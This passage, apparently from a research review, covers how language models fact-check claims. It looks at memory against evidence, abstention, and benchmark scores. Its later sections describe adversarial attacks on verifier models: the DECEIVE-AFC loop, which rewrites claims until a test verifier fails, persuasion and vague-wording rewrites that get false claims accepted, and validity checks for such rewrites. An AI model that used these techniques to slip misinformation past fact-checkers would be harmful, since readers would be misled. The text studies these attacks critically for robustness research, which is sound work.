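| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained with evidence removed | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The figures after one removal overstate how much the models rely on memory, because the document may still contain evidence that settles the claim. Several sentences may have settled it, or the model may have cited the wrong sentence, so that the right one was not removed. The figures after four removals are a better measure, and by then Gemini and Qwen had almost stopped giving the original label.

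The comparison that makes ordinary fine-tuning look so bad has a flaw. Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model apparently saw only "supported" and "refuted" in training. It may have kept its verdicts because it had never learned to give a third one. Adding training examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer almost eliminated the problem, with little loss of accuracy.

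### When the evidence contradicts memory

An early study of this conflict used question answering. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked each question in seven different wordings and grouped the answers that agreed. They defined memory strength as

Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Seven matching answers score 0, the maximum, and a split of five to two scores about −0.60. The formula measures consistency, so a model can have a strong memory of a wrong answer.

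They then showed each model a sentence that gave a different answer. The models kept their remembered answer more often when the memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept its answer on 50% of the questions from Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known subjects, and on 13% of those from popQA, which includes more obscure ones. Adding two paraphrases of the contrary sentence cut the Natural Questions figure to 11%. Claude 3.5 kept its answer on only 2% of the Natural Questions items but chose "uncertain" on 42%. One unsourced sentence is a poor reason to abandon a well-known fact, so GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to keep its answers.

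Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested this on real claims from QuanTemp, PolitiFact and Snopes. They asked seven models for repeated verdicts without evidence and counted a model as confident about a claim if it always gave the same verdict. They then supplied false evidence when the model's memory was right and accurate evidence when it was wrong. The table shows how often five of the models gave the right verdict after seeing the evidence, for claims they had been confident about.

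| Model | Right memory, false evidence (%) | Wrong memory, accurate evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 | 30.8 |

GPT-4o-mini changed about 60% of its correct verdicts when given false evidence, but only 25% of its wrong ones when given accurate evidence. Wrong memories may be harder to change, but the gap could also come from differences in the evidence. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original, whereas the accurate evidence came from the datasets and may have been less direct. Claims that a model consistently gets "wrong" are also more likely to be mislabeled, and good evidence would not change its verdict to match a mistaken label.

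### Names and wording

To find out how much a model relies on names, Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B judge AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that Qwen accepted dropped from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims it rejected rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. The average of these two shares fell from 63% to 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

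Wording alone therefore helped Qwen very little. The BERT model that Schuster and colleagues trained on FEVER's claims alone could use wording cues even when it had no information about the person in a claim. A prompted model's memory is useful across datasets and still helps when claims are reworded, but not when the names are removed.

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to recall of how events turned out. As a control, they used GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all the claims. It accepted more true claims after masking. But GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model and had little ability to lose. Its accuracy on the original claims was 60.6%, below the 67.9% it would have scored by always answering "refuted".

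Masking can also make a claim impossible to check. In one example, the software wrongly labeled COVID-19 as a person, so the claim became that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Qwen could answer only true or false, so it may have answered "false" only because the claim could not be checked.

### Claims newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised the labels of claims made after its training ended, but its training data may still contain enough information to judge them. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu*, collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, write a fact-checking article on each claim from memory, and compared the facts in it with those in the real article. By this measure, the models already had much of the evidence for 17% to 29% of the claims.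 Many new claims depend on old facts, sometimes on several that nobody had yet put together.

He and colleagues call these claims potentially contaminated, but much of this is knowledge a fact-checker would want a model to have. The label is also approximate, since two human judges agreed with the two language-based versions of the measure on 76% and 82% of a sample.

Familiar claims inflated the models' macro-F1 by up to 11.3 points, and all six models scored below 56% on claims unfamiliar to every one of them. Part of that difference may be because familiar claims are easier for other reasons. The models also searched more precisely when they already knew about a claim, so memory can improve a search-enabled verifier's score even when its verdict cites a web page.

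### When memory is worth using

Language models can sometimes judge claims from memory as well as they can with search results, and faster. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods of judging claims without evidence on nine datasets. The paper's own method, INTRA, trains small classifiers on the activity in a model's middle layers. With Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA reached an AUROC of 0.777. Giving the same model five Google results and asking it directly produced the same score but took about 20 times as much computing time.

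Search was still better with the other two models, by 5 points for Ministral 8B and 7 for Phi-4-mini. INTRA's training claims came from Llama 3.1 8B's own answers, which may have helped INTRA on that model. GPT-4.1, asked directly without search, scored 0.840, higher than any of the small models with search. But the researchers suspect that some of the older datasets are contaminated.

Search can also introduce errors. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o check 697 atomic claims, 532 of them false, from news stories it had written on request. Adding Google results cut the share of claims with no verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share with wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. Correct verdicts rose from 201 to 371 on the false claims but fell from 143 to 111 on the 165 true ones. Irrelevant search results caused more than half of the wrong verdicts.

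In the same study, when GPT-4o had to rely on memory instead of search, it made an error or gave no verdict on 39% of the claims from national or international stories and 80% of those from local ones.

A fact-checker can weigh its memory against a conflicting source as it would weigh two sources with different track records. This again assumes that errors are independent and that only two verdicts are possible. If memory is correct for 99% of capital cities and a web page for 90%, memory is correct in 92% of their disagreements. If memory is correct for 60% of ticket prices and museums' own price lists for 95%, memory is correct in only 7% of their disagreements.

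A verifier can seldom estimate how reliable its memory is, and the consistency of its answers is a poor guide. In Sun and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 answered consistently on 93% of the claims, but only 65% of those answers were right, compared with 89% for Qwen3 32B. A fact-checker can instead ask the model for one verdict without evidence and another with it, and look for a better source if the two disagree. The published verdict should still rest on evidence that a reader can inspect, which a model's memory doesn't provide.

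## Saying that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting

A verifier has good reason to abstain when its evidence doesn't settle the claim or when it has good evidence on both sides. For the claim that children get into a museum free on Sundays, a page that gives only the museum's opening date is insufficient, so the verifier should search again and abstain if it finds nothing better. If the museum's website says they do but its current leaflet says children pay every day, the verifier should report the conflict, unless a date or some other cue shows which to trust.

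A verifier can err by giving a verdict without enough evidence, which may mislead readers, or by abstaining when the evidence settles the claim, which leaves a person to check it. A test has to measure both errors, because a verifier that always abstains never makes the first.

### Coverage and accuracy on decided claims

Coverage is the share of claims that a verifier decides:

claims decided ÷ all claims.

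Accuracy on decided claims, also called selective accuracy, is

right verdicts ÷ claims decided.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims that its evidence settles, and abstains on those where it is least confident.

| Claims it abstains on | Coverage | Right verdicts | Accuracy on decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 80% |
| The 30 least confident | 70% | 64 | 91% |
| The 60 least confident | 40% | 39 | 98% |

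Abstaining on 30 claims removes 14 wrong verdicts and 16 right ones. Accuracy rises only because the verifier is wrong more often when it is less confident. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, abstaining would lower coverage and leave accuracy at about 80%.

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, measured this trade-off on medical exam questions. GPT-5.5 judged each possible answer true or false, using notes built from a database of medical facts. When it had to decide every time, it was right on 95.6% of the answers. When it could also say "unknown", it decided 96.8% of them and was right on 96.0% of those. Its accuracy on the answers it decided was thus only 0.4 points higher, while its right verdicts fell to 92.9% of the total. If its other verdicts stayed the same, about 84% of its abstentions (2.7 of 3.2 points) replaced right verdicts.

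### Abstaining with complete evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the gold evidence from the document store to the final verdict. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (the adversarial claims from the 2019 contest) and 100 from AVeriTeC. Their verifier, Qwen3.5 9B, read up to eight passages per claim.

They first used small stores that held only the annotated evidence, so that finding it was easy. After the model gave its verdict, a program applied four rules and changed any verdict that failed one to "not enough information":

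- The model must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict.
- For a "supported" verdict, it must have reported that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- If it marked passages as pointing both ways, the verdict must be "conflicting", and a "conflicting" verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call must confirm that the evidence shows who said what and when.

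A single search gave the verifier complete gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still got 62 of the 228 wrong, most often by answering "not enough information" when the label was "supported" or "refuted". It did this on 34 claims, and it had complete evidence for 33 of them.

| Wrong abstentions with complete evidence | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
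| The model abstained | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| A rule overturned the model's verdict | 2 | 2 | 14 | 18 |

Ten of the 18 overturned verdicts had been right, and seven of those ten were overturned because of the check on reported speech. The check's crude trigger selected the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" for review because it treated "states" as a verb.

In five other cases, the model's output was contradictory. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning was that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict was "supported". A rule detected the contradiction but could only trigger an abstention. Following the model's marks on the passages would have given the right verdict in all five cases.

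The rules turned five wrong verdicts into correct abstentions, but on AVeriTeC they cut accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% for always answering "refuted". Without a record of the verdicts before the rules were applied, the model itself would have seemed overcautious.

Some of the model's own 15 abstentions are defensible. Given a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, it declined to reject the claim that the film is horror, and a film can be both. Whether one genre rules out another is a matter of convention, as with FEVER's advice about Shakira's nationality. On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted that as refutation, but the model abstained because the evidence didn't address the event itself. On four more, it didn't take a final step such as dividing two figures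 to check a percentage. Claude proposed these categories and nobody validated them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved outputs.

### Full document stores

The researchers then gave the same verifier all of FEVER's Wikipedia (about 20.8 million passages) and the full collection of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. The table compares the two conditions.

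| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, small store (%) | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Accuracy, full store (%) | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| Right on supported and refuted claims | 57 → 56 of 66 | 44 → 45 of 62 | 59 → 34 of 87 |
| Right on "not enough information" claims | 24 → 6 of 34 | 25 → 8 of 31 | 6 → 1 of 7 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, almost all of the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". The small stores had nothing on the subject of 39 of these 65 claims, so abstaining was easy. Full Wikipedia has pages on their subjects, and the model usually gave a firm verdict after reading them. The same verifier therefore made both errors, abstaining on claims that its evidence settled and deciding claims when it had related text that, according to the labels, didn't settle them. Some of those firm verdicts may be justified, because nobody checked whether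 the passages contained evidence the annotators had missed.

The loss on AVeriTeC is harder to explain because the evidence changed in form as well as quantity. The small stores held the annotators' short answers, while the full ones held web pages. Of the 99 claims that cite a page, 60 had at least one cited page missing.

More elaborate searching didn't recover the loss. One method, which asked the model whether its evidence was sufficient and searched again for whatever was missing, gained 1 to 4 points in the most controlled run. A second, which planned questions in advance, showed no clear gain. An agent that chose its own searches used 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored 6 points higher on AVeriTeC, but the margin of error ran from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, which is also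 within the margin of error. Repeating the single search changed 32 of the 293 verdicts, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

The 2019 attacks in FEVER 2.0 still work to some extent. With the small stores, the verifier was right on 86% of FEVER's supported and refuted claims and 71% of FEVER 2.0's. On the 714 further claims, checked against full Wikipedia, the published scores imply 86% for FEVER and 62% for FEVER 2.0. Some of that gap comes from replies that ran past the length limit. This happened in 33 of the 498 FEVER 2.0 runs and 5 of the 216 FEVER runs. The model is small, so a leading model might do much better.

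### Ten models on the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages for all 293 claims to see whether the abstentions were specific to one model. They were not yet using the check on reported speech. The last column shows the number of wrong abstentions on the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", including those caused by the other three rules.

| Model | FEVER (%) | FEVER 2.0 (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | Wrong abstentions, of 215 |
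|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 84.0 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.0 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 40 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0 | 78.5 | 60.0 | 43 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 60 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 75 |
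| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 82 |

All ten models abstained on some of these claims, and the smallest model abstained least often. It may have had an advantage because the researchers had used these claims while developing the system. The rules caused 85 of the 476 wrong abstentions, so most came from the models themselves. At least seven models failed to decide the same 26 claims, 15 of them from AVeriTeC. The researchers didn't check whether the passages in this test were sufficient, so some of these abstentions may have been reasonable.

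### The rare verdicts in the AVeriTeC contests

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for each verdict. A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence covers enough of the annotators' evidence. None of the seven teams scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and the average scores were 0.03 and 0.02 respectively.

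The next contest used claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on stronger models. The table gives scores from both contests.

| System | Model giving the verdict | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC, 2025 winner | Qwen3 14B | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
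| HUMANE, 2026 winner | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Organisers' baseline, 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The 2026 contest had a lower threshold for evidence, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Its leading systems did far better on supported and refuted claims than on the two rare verdicts, and the weakest system overall had the best score on "not enough evidence".

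These scores rest on very few claims. The 2026 test set had about 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence" and 7 labelled "conflicting", so HUMANE's 0.29 on the conflicting claims represents two of them. Poor evidence can also lower a score even when the verdict is right. The contests give teams little reason to improve on these two verdicts, which together made up only 5.9% of the 2025 claims, and some teams that year never predicted them.

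In a 2025 human evaluation, members of the teams and two volunteers gave their own verdicts on the evidence that the systems had retrieved, so people and systems judged the same evidence. The systems agreed with about 80% of the human "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, but with only 24% of the "insufficient" verdicts and 6% of the "conflicting" ones. When people judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had given a firm verdict 70% of the time. The systems therefore had particular trouble recognising when to abstain.

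### Larger models and reasoning models

Research on question answering suggests that larger and smaller models tend to make different errors. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the text was sufficient but often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when it was insufficient. The smaller Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often answered wrongly or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

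Supplying text also made the larger models more likely to answer. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without any text and 52% with it, and Gemini's rate dropped from 100% to 18.6%. Similarly, Qwen3.5 9B gave firm verdicts more often once it had pages on a claim's subject.

The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, through memory, inference or lucky guesses. A rule to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would discard those answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence, which raised accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10%. This method suits a chatbot better than a fact-checker, who has to show readers evidence even if the model's answer from memory is correct.

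*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often it abstained when it should. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less, on average, than their ordinary versions. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally made abstention worse, although it improved their accuracy on answerable problems.

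The likely cause is that this training rewards right answers to questions that have one, so a model gets little reward for saying that a question can't be answered. A prompt that described when to abstain helped but didn't solve the problem. The study tested models such as GPT-4o and o1 on questions rather than claims, so it gives a reason to test current reasoning verifiers but can't predict their scores.

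### Remedies and their cost in coverage

*Twin Worlds*, by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), tests whether an answer depends on the evidence or on what the model remembers about the names in it. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers from the original text.
2. Software replaces the people, organisations, places and dates with invented ones, consistently in the question and the evidence, to make three new versions.
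3. The model answers each version, and the software translates any invented names back.
4. The system gives the original answer if at least two of the three match it, and otherwise abstains.

The table shows the results on FEVER, with each claim treated as a question. Accuracy counts correct abstentions as right.

| Model | Coverage, plain prompt (%) | Coverage, Twin Worlds (%) | Accuracy, plain prompt (%) | Accuracy, Twin Worlds (%) |
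|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 67.9 | 65.1 | 62.6 | 65.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5 | 61.4 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34.9 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 58.6 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose 3 points while its coverage fell 3, and Llama's accuracy rose 9 points while its coverage fell 22. Mistral's coverage rose, even though the method can only turn answers into abstentions, so another difference between the runs, such as the prompt, must explain at least that rise. Simply encouraging GPT-5.1 to abstain worked much worse, cutting its coverage to 15.7% and its accuracy to 40.0%.

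The benefit was clearer on FaithEval, a set of questions that the supplied text doesn't answer. GPT-5.1 abstained on 5.1% of them with a plain prompt and on 70.1% with Twin Worlds. On HotpotQA, where the text contains the answers, it abstained on 0.3% with Twin Worlds. The method needs three extra answers per question, and it could cause wrong abstentions when a claim depends on ordinary background knowledge. If the evidence says that Acme's founder was born in Lille and the method replaces "Lille" with an invented name, a reader can no longer conclude that she was born in France.

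Training is another option. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025, revised 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained four open models to assess each document, name the type of conflict between the documents, and then answer or refuse. They tested the models on 736 questions, 128 of which couldn't be answered from the documents. Before training, no model's F1 for refusing exceeded 0.429. Afterwards, all four scored at least 0.826. A model that always refused would score about 0.30.

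A model with an F1 that high could have wrongly refused at most 54 of the 608 answerable questions, or 9%, even if it refused all 128 unanswerable ones. The gain may be smaller on other material, because the unanswerable questions in training and testing came from the same source.

Abstention can also trigger a further check. When GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" to a medical option, Ranjan and colleagues looked up the relevant terms in a medical dictionary and had the model judge all the options again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, and the model then decided nearly every option. This approach works only if a better source exists.

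### Agreement among people

AVeriTeC's labels don't show all of the disagreement among its annotators. For the 2025 test set, one annotator gathered evidence and gave a verdict, and another gave a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, two more rounds of annotation followed, and the organisers discarded the claim if those verdicts also differed. Claims that fall between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" are probably among those most likely to be discarded, so the test may contain fewer ambiguous claims than a fact-checker's ordinary work. HoVer avoids the distinction by merging the two verdicts.

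People agree fairly well on narrower questions. Three annotators in the Twin Worlds study judged whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers for Mishra and colleagues agreed on which of five conflict types applied to 95% of the benchmark examples and 83% of the training examples.

Much of the difficulty in claim verification seems to lie in deciding which inferences to allow. Two careful people can read the same passage about a science-fiction film and disagree on whether it refutes the claim that the film is a horror film. Developers can reduce such disagreements by giving annotators and models the same written rules, for example on whether a satirical source refutes a claim. For claims that remain disputed, a benchmark could publish how the annotators' verdicts were split, so that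 a model loses less credit for abstaining on an evenly divided claim than on a clear one.

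## Adversarial claims written by language models

People can disagree about the right verdict even on a carefully written claim. The problem is worse when a language model rewrites a claim to fool a verifier, because the rewrite may change the claim's meaning, and a verdict marked wrong may then be right. Model-written claims have lowered the accuracy of search-enabled verifiers by 15 to 25 points, but it is less clear how many of them are fair tests.

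### From rules to a loop

Thorne and colleagues' 2019 rules made the same change to every claim that fitted a pattern. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that one of the leading teams in the 2019 FEVER 2.0 contest instead gave GPT-2 a text and a target verdict and had it write a claim to match. Liu and colleagues' survey of attacks describes a 2021 experiment in which a language model rewrote FEVER claims in conversational English. One search method's recall, the share of the needed documents that it found, fell from 90% to 72.2% in that experiment.

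Newer systems also test each claim and revise it. DECEIVE-AFC, which Ou and colleagues introduced in February 2026, works in a loop:

1. A writer model rewrites the claim, for example to make its key facts harder to search for or to add a reasoning step.
2. A test verifier, standing in for the system under attack, gives a verdict.
3. A separate check compares the meaning of the rewrite with that of the original.
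4. A planner uses both results to decide whether to stop or ask for another revision, up to a limit of ten rounds.

GPT-4o wrote and evaluated the claims, and GPT-4o-search-preview, a version with web search, was the test verifier. Ou and colleagues then gave the finished claims to three other search-enabled verifiers: HiSS, which works step by step; LEMMA, which adds the results of several searches to the model's reasoning; and DEFAME, which chooses its search tools in stages. The paper doesn't state which language models ran inside these three systems, so their results can't be attributed to particular models.

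The 1,642 real claims were about half true and half false, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The middle column gives accuracy under the most damaging of the character-level edits the team borrowed from FactEval.

| Verifier | Original claims | Worst character noise | DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 55.2 | 51.1 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 70.6 | 53.7 |
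| Test verifier | 90.5 | not reported | 57.4 |

The reported attack success rates on the three target systems are 4% to 12% for character noise and 19% to 31% for DECEIVE-AFC. These rates exaggerate the difference because they don't seem to be calculated the same way. The character noise rates are close to the drop in accuracy in percentage points, while the DECEIVE-AFC rates are about 1.25 times the drop. DECEIVE-AFC lowered DEFAME's accuracy clearly more than character noise did (25 points against 8), but LEMMA's only somewhat more (15 against 11). It left LEMMA close to guessing, and LEMMA's published precision and recall imply that it gave the same verdict to about 78% of the rewritten claims.

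The result for the test verifier is harder to interpret, because the loop kept revising a claim until that verifier failed. Suppose a harmless rewording has a 4% chance of changing the verdict, simply because the model's answers are unstable. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten rewordings changes the verdict is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%,

which is close to the 36.6% success rate that Ou and colleagues report. Ten neutral paraphrases of each claim would have shown how much of the effect comes from repeated attempts. The other three systems took no part in the loop, so their losses are better evidence that the rewrites themselves cause errors.

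Some of those errors may come from search. Ou and colleagues note that the test verifier often finds a fact-checker's article that contains the original claim and its verdict. A rewrite that hides the claim's wording could make that article harder to find, so the verifier would have to judge the claim from other evidence. Blocking fact-checking sites for both the original and rewritten claims would separate this effect from any effect of the rewrite on the model's reasoning.

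### What a "no contradiction" rule lets through

During the loop, DECEIVE-AFC requires the original claim and the rewrite to imply each other, as judged by a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and to score at least 0.85 on a measure of similarity. The final check is looser, requiring only a similarity of 0.7 and no explicit contradiction, and people review the claims that pass it but fail the stricter check. Ou and colleagues argue that an effective attack often needs a subtle shift in meaning. They don't report how many claims people reviewed or how often the reviewers agreed.

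A rewrite can avoid contradicting a claim and still deserve a different verdict. Suppose the evidence says that a museum raised its fee from €10 to €12, and the original claim is that it doubled its fee. None of these rewrites contradicts the original:

| Rewrite | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The museum now charges twice its old fee | refuted |
| The museum doubled its fee and has a café | refuted |
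| The museum raised its fee | supported |
| Some visitors think the museum doubled its fee | not enough information |

To keep the label fixed, a rewrite of a false claim must imply the original, because anything that implies a falsehood is false, and a rewrite of a true claim must follow from the original, because anything that follows from a truth is true. The strict check ensures both conditions if the model's judgements are accurate, but the final check guarantees neither. The human review may have caught most of the bad rewrites, but the paper gives no figures to confirm this.

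Ou and colleagues also ran the loop without its meaning check and applied the final check to the results. The share of verdicts that flipped rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share of valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Removing the meaning check therefore reduced the share of flips that passed the final check, a lenient test, from about 87% to about 53%. A study that counted only flipped verdicts would have rated the unchecked attack as slightly better.

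### Counting only the rewrites that keep the claim

In April 2026, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, proposed a stricter way to count successes. They break each claim into units with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth. In "The museum raised its fee in 2019", these are the museum, raised, its fee and in 2019. A rewrite is valid only if every unit of the original can still be recovered from it, as judged by a language-inference model and by explicit checks on details such as dates and quantities. Extra statements are allowed. The valid success rate is

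(valid rewrites that changed a correct verdict) ÷ (claims judged correctly before).

This is the right direction of implication for false claims, and Cen and colleagues attacked only false claims. GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B each rewrote 400 refuted FEVER claims in five ways, without feedback from a verifier. Both verifiers were fine-tuned, one from Gemma 7B and the other from BERT, so the study is more informative about the quality of the rewrites than about prompted verifiers.

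In one example, the original claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, but the evidence gives 2007. Mistral rewrote the claim to say that the film was made in 2007 and that some insiders claimed 2005. The verifier's verdict changed, so the rewrite counts as a successful attack under an ordinary success rate, even though it corrected the original error.

The most extreme result came from rewrites that removed or weakened details. In one set, the raw success rate was 78.4% and the valid rate was 0.27%. Both figures are consistent with a base of 375 claims, so only one of 294 apparent successes kept the original claim. Removing the false detail from a false claim can easily make it true, so such rewrites are especially likely to produce invalid attacks.

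The other kinds of rewriting also often changed the claim's meaning. Two annotators checked 400 rewrites, split equally across writers and methods, and the published figures imply that they judged 45% valid. The automatic check matched their judgments on 87.5% of the sample. But the annotators judged 19% of the rewrites that passed the check to be invalid, so even the valid success rate may be too high.

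The choice of validity rule also has a large effect. Another version of the paper used a different rule, verifier and set of writers, and Qwen2.5 32B's rewrites by omission had a raw success rate of 55.5% and a valid rate of 52.0%. The same kind of attack thus appears almost entirely valid in that version and almost entirely invalid in the other. The rule may not explain the whole gap, since the models also differ, but both raw and valid success rates need to be reported with their definitions.

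Attributed statements are still difficult even under the stricter rule. In GPT-4.1's version of the film claim, insider reports "have indicated" that the film dates from 2010, and Cen and colleagues count this version as valid. Strictly, the claim is about what some reports contain. The evidence gives the film's date but doesn't mention any reports, so a careful verifier could answer "not enough information" if it had that option.

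When Cen and colleagues repaired faulty rewrites of claims, the repaired versions kept more of the original meaning but were less effective at fooling the verifier. This suggests that some of the original success came from the faults.

### Persuasive wording

Disinformation often uses slogans, appeals to patriotism and other persuasive language. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such language affects verifiers. The researchers had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite true and false claims with 23 persuasion techniques, then kept the 15 that preserved the original verdict in more than 80% of a human-checked sample. The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes tables.

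The table gives accuracy in per cent when the verifier is given the gold evidence and doesn't have to search for it. "Average" covers all 15 versions of each claim. For "worst", an attacker who can query the verifier chooses the version with the highest probability of a wrong verdict.

| Verifier | FEVER, original | Average | Worst | FEVEROUS, original | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
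| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.3 | 76.4 | 16.4 | 89.4 | 72.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 76.1 | 12.7 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 89.3 | 77.1 | 15.3 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 14.6 |

The prompted Llama lost about as much accuracy as the fine-tuned one, so training on FEVER didn't cause the weakness. Neutral paraphrases lowered accuracy much less, and RoBERTa still scored 91.2% on FEVER and 88.2% on FEVEROUS.

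The worst-case figures look catastrophic, but many of the chosen rewrites may be invalid. In the human-checked sample, 9.8% of the rewrites no longer had their original verdict, mostly because they had become too vague or subjective to check. If such faults occur independently, the chance that a claim has at least one faulty version among its 15 is

1 − 0.902¹⁵ ≈ 79%.

An attacker who picks the rewrite most likely to get a "wrong" verdict will tend to pick faulty rewrites. The researchers checked a random sample of rewrites, not the ones this attacker selected, so the true worst-case accuracy is unknown.

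Most of the average loss came from true claims. Leite and colleagues define attack success as the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. With gold evidence, RoBERTa switched from "true" to "false" on 39.2% of the persuasively rewritten FEVER claims and 44.9% of the FEVEROUS ones, but from "false" to "true" on only 7.0% and 3.9%. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because a claim that "everyone is celebrating" a hit song adds something the evidence doesn't support, and the verifier could only answer "true" or "false".

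Vague wording got false claims accepted most often, 38% of the time on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. For example, the verifier accepted a claim about how long a bird's eggs take to hatch when "50 days" was changed to "approximately one and a half months", although the evidence gives about 30 days. Repeating part of the claim succeeded 25% of the time on FEVER and 10% on FEVEROUS. Attacks on someone's reputation and changes of subject succeeded less than 5% of the time.

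At least one published attack counts as a success only because of a labelling error. FEVER labels the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record as false, but the gold evidence describes the album as her fourth studio album and "third major-label record". RoBERTa rejected the original claim and accepted a version that appealed to "true fans of American music". The study counts this as a successful attack, although the second verdict was correct.

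Leite and colleagues tested retrieval separately. They used each claim as the search query and measured recall as the share of the gold evidence found in the top five results. The table shows how many percentage points recall fell. BM25 matches keywords, while Contriever compares numerical representations of meaning.

| Rewriting | BM25, FEVER | Contriever, FEVER | BM25, FEVEROUS | Contriever, FEVEROUS |
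|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 52.8 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
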